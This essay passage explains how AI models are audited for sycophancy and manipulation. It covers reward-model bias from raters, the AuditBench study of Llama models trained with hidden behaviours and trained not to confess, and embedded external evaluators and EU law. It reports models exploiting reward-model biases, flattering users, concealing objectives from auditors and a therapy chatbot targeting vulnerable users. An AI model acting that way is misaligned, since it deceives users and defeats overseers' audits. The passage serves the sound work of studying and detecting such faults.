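Real reward models don't fit perfectly, so a slight bias among raters might not carry over. Shapira and colleagues show that it must carry over if the average exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and every P, both actual and predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.125. A consistent 60% preference for agreement gives an average of 0.41, well above the threshold. A 52% preference gives 0.08, which is below it, so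 the auditor would have to test the reward model itself. Outsiders can do this with public reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did.

Thumbs-up ratings are harder to audit because each user normally sees only one answer. A company could randomly show different users matched answers and compare how often each gets a thumbs-up. It could also ask independent raters to judge the same answers, to test whether people favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves.

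### Strained raters

The same people may also rate answers differently under different working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under lasting psychological strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings unconditionally and put off practical advice. A model trained on their ratings could pick up this style. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but there are no findings yet.

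Suppose that strained raters make a fifth of all judgements and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer. The overall preference then shifts by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% of judgements will favour the validating answer, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.12. With strong training (β = 5 in the earlier formula), a model that started by giving both answers equally often would give the validating one about 65% of the time.

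Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if they all worked under similar conditions. The shift would also be hard to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't reveal the shift, since they could all be leaning the same way, and testing the reward model on more of their ratings would have the same flaw.

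Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters come to prefer unconditional validation more strongly as they see more distressing material, but only someone with developers' private records could check it. They also expect models' validating style to be strongest in replies to distressed or lonely people, and models trained under different rating conditions to differ most in those replies. Finally, they expect affected models to offer more validation relative to practical help, and to give more support and fewer refusals when a message might indicate a risk of self-harm.

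Their protocol uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and messages on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. A model answers each prompt at least five times. One measure is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect them to coping strategies or outside help. A reply with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, and a reply with one of each scores 1.

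The planned pilot would apply these measures to three versions of Tülu 3 from different stages of training. It can show whether the measures work, but not whether strain causes anything, because the versions also differ in their data and training methods. Because GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used in preference training, the pilot might detect a style passed from one model to another.

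The hypothesis is plausible but has little direct support. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and it is unclear how many of them also compare chatbot answers. A company might also make its chatbot warm on purpose. The researchers suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, though these would need careful ethical review. A gentler first step would be to insert the same matched pairs at random times in ordinary shifts and check whether raters' choices change as the shift goes on.

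Audits of ratings would miss faults that come from other parts of training. They can't trace a bias to pretraining (cross-tuning is better suited to that), and they wouldn't detect the sycophancy in many demonstrations. They may also find only a slight skew in data that later produces extreme behaviour, as happened when the therapy chatbot learned from conversations that had passed a filter. An auditor who finds a slight skew still has to examine the trained model.

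### The model's aims

Some audits look for aims or habits that a model doesn't reveal when asked. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) studied a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) used some of the same techniques on a much larger set of models.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, training some versions on thousands of example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

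The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many requests to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
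| Chat, plus many answers whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role or influence its answer. A model trained to hide something when it speaks as an assistant may reveal it when continuing a document instead. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When the auditing agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better with these tools than with ordinary chat.

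More evidence didn't always lead to more correct answers. Sometimes the agent used a tool too little, failed to separate useful clues from noise, or saw the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting methods.

Success also depended on the behaviour. Flattery was easy to find because the models flattered the agent in ordinary conversation. Deference to users was harder to find, and the agent identified it in only 17 of 64 attempts using ordinary chat. That number rose to 41 when the agent used the other program's longer test conversations, but these made it worse at spotting a concern for animal welfare. An auditor looking for sycophancy should therefore use multi-turn conversations, but may need other methods for other behaviours.

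How a model had learned its behaviour mattered even more. Having a model continue raw text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents. It helped much less with behaviours learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher training against confession. The therapy chatbot learned from conversations and ratings, so its targeting of vulnerable users would probably be among the harder faults to find. But nobody trained it to hide this targeting, and a stronger auditor than Haiku would presumably do better.

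Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right. A company auditing a real model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. It would have to investigate all ten guesses, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many false alarms the agent would raise on a model with no hidden behaviour.

Once an audit has found that a model flatters users, or claims more generosity than it shows, learning why still requires changing what the model believes will be rewarded, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

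### Matching the audit to the fault

Most of the faults in the earlier cases could show up in more than one kind of audit, but one usually offers the clearest evidence:

| Case | Best audit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Face classifier | Training data | How noisy the labels are, and whether the network says "sad" more often than the labellers |
| Moral advice | Training data | Whether raters prefer "no" to a matched "yes", however the question is worded |
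| Centaur | Effects on people | Whether prices or wordings chosen with its help lead volunteers to worse decisions |
| Twitter's feed | Effects on people | Whether users want the posts it promotes, compared with a chronological feed |
| GPT-4o update | Training data | Whether agreeing answers get more thumbs-up than matched corrections |
| Therapy chatbot | Model's aims | Whether its advice changes when the notes describe the same user as gullible |
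| False promises and concessions | Model's aims | Whether generous words match the system's plans, and whether they stop when they no longer pay |

Existing tests with reversed questions already reveal the bias in moral advice, and an audit of ratings would help explain it. There may be nothing to find in Centaur, since nobody has shown that it can steer real people.

### Who can carry them out

Outsiders can do some of this auditing without permission. Anyone with enough money can recruit volunteers to talk to a public chatbot, and Milli and colleagues audited Twitter with a browser extension. But only developers have the private ratings and the saved copies of a model from different stages of training, and they decide who else can see them.

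Until recently, developers gave outside evaluators little more than the finished product. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model and its raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report (METR, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. But its study of o3 supports the argument, since researchers saw the model's growing tendency to please the grader only when they compared copies of the model from different stages of development.

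Both companies allowed more outside scrutiny in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

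In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work most relevant to manipulation, a six-week review. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game rewards. A review like this might have shown that the release tests for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy.

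Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for models that try to undermine their own safety controls, which is a different problem from manipulating users. Apollo also secured the right to publicly disclose the limits on its work, so if it reports no problems, readers will be able to tell whether restrictions kept it from looking.

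The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the new agreements fall short of what OpenAI promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo describes its access as "scoped".

Money could also make these audits less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the developer can't block its reports.

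### The EU's rule on manipulation

Manipulation found in an audit isn't necessarily illegal. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged recovering addicts to use heroin would presumably meet this condition, while a sales pitch that wrongly described a watch case as silicone probably wouldn't. Sycophantic advice that makes people less willing to apologise is harder to judge, because the harm depends on what happens to their relationships afterwards.

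The condition is also hard to test. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to significant harm, so the DeepMind study used small sums and invented products. A regulator would have to infer the likely harm from evidence such as the advice a chatbot gives to simulated users in danger, low-stakes experiments, and records of what happened to real users.

Akbulut and colleagues use a broader standard that also covers failed attempts, and they point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If a shopping assistant tricked ten million people into wasting €5 each, they would lose €50 million in total, but it might be hard to show that any one of them had suffered significant harm.
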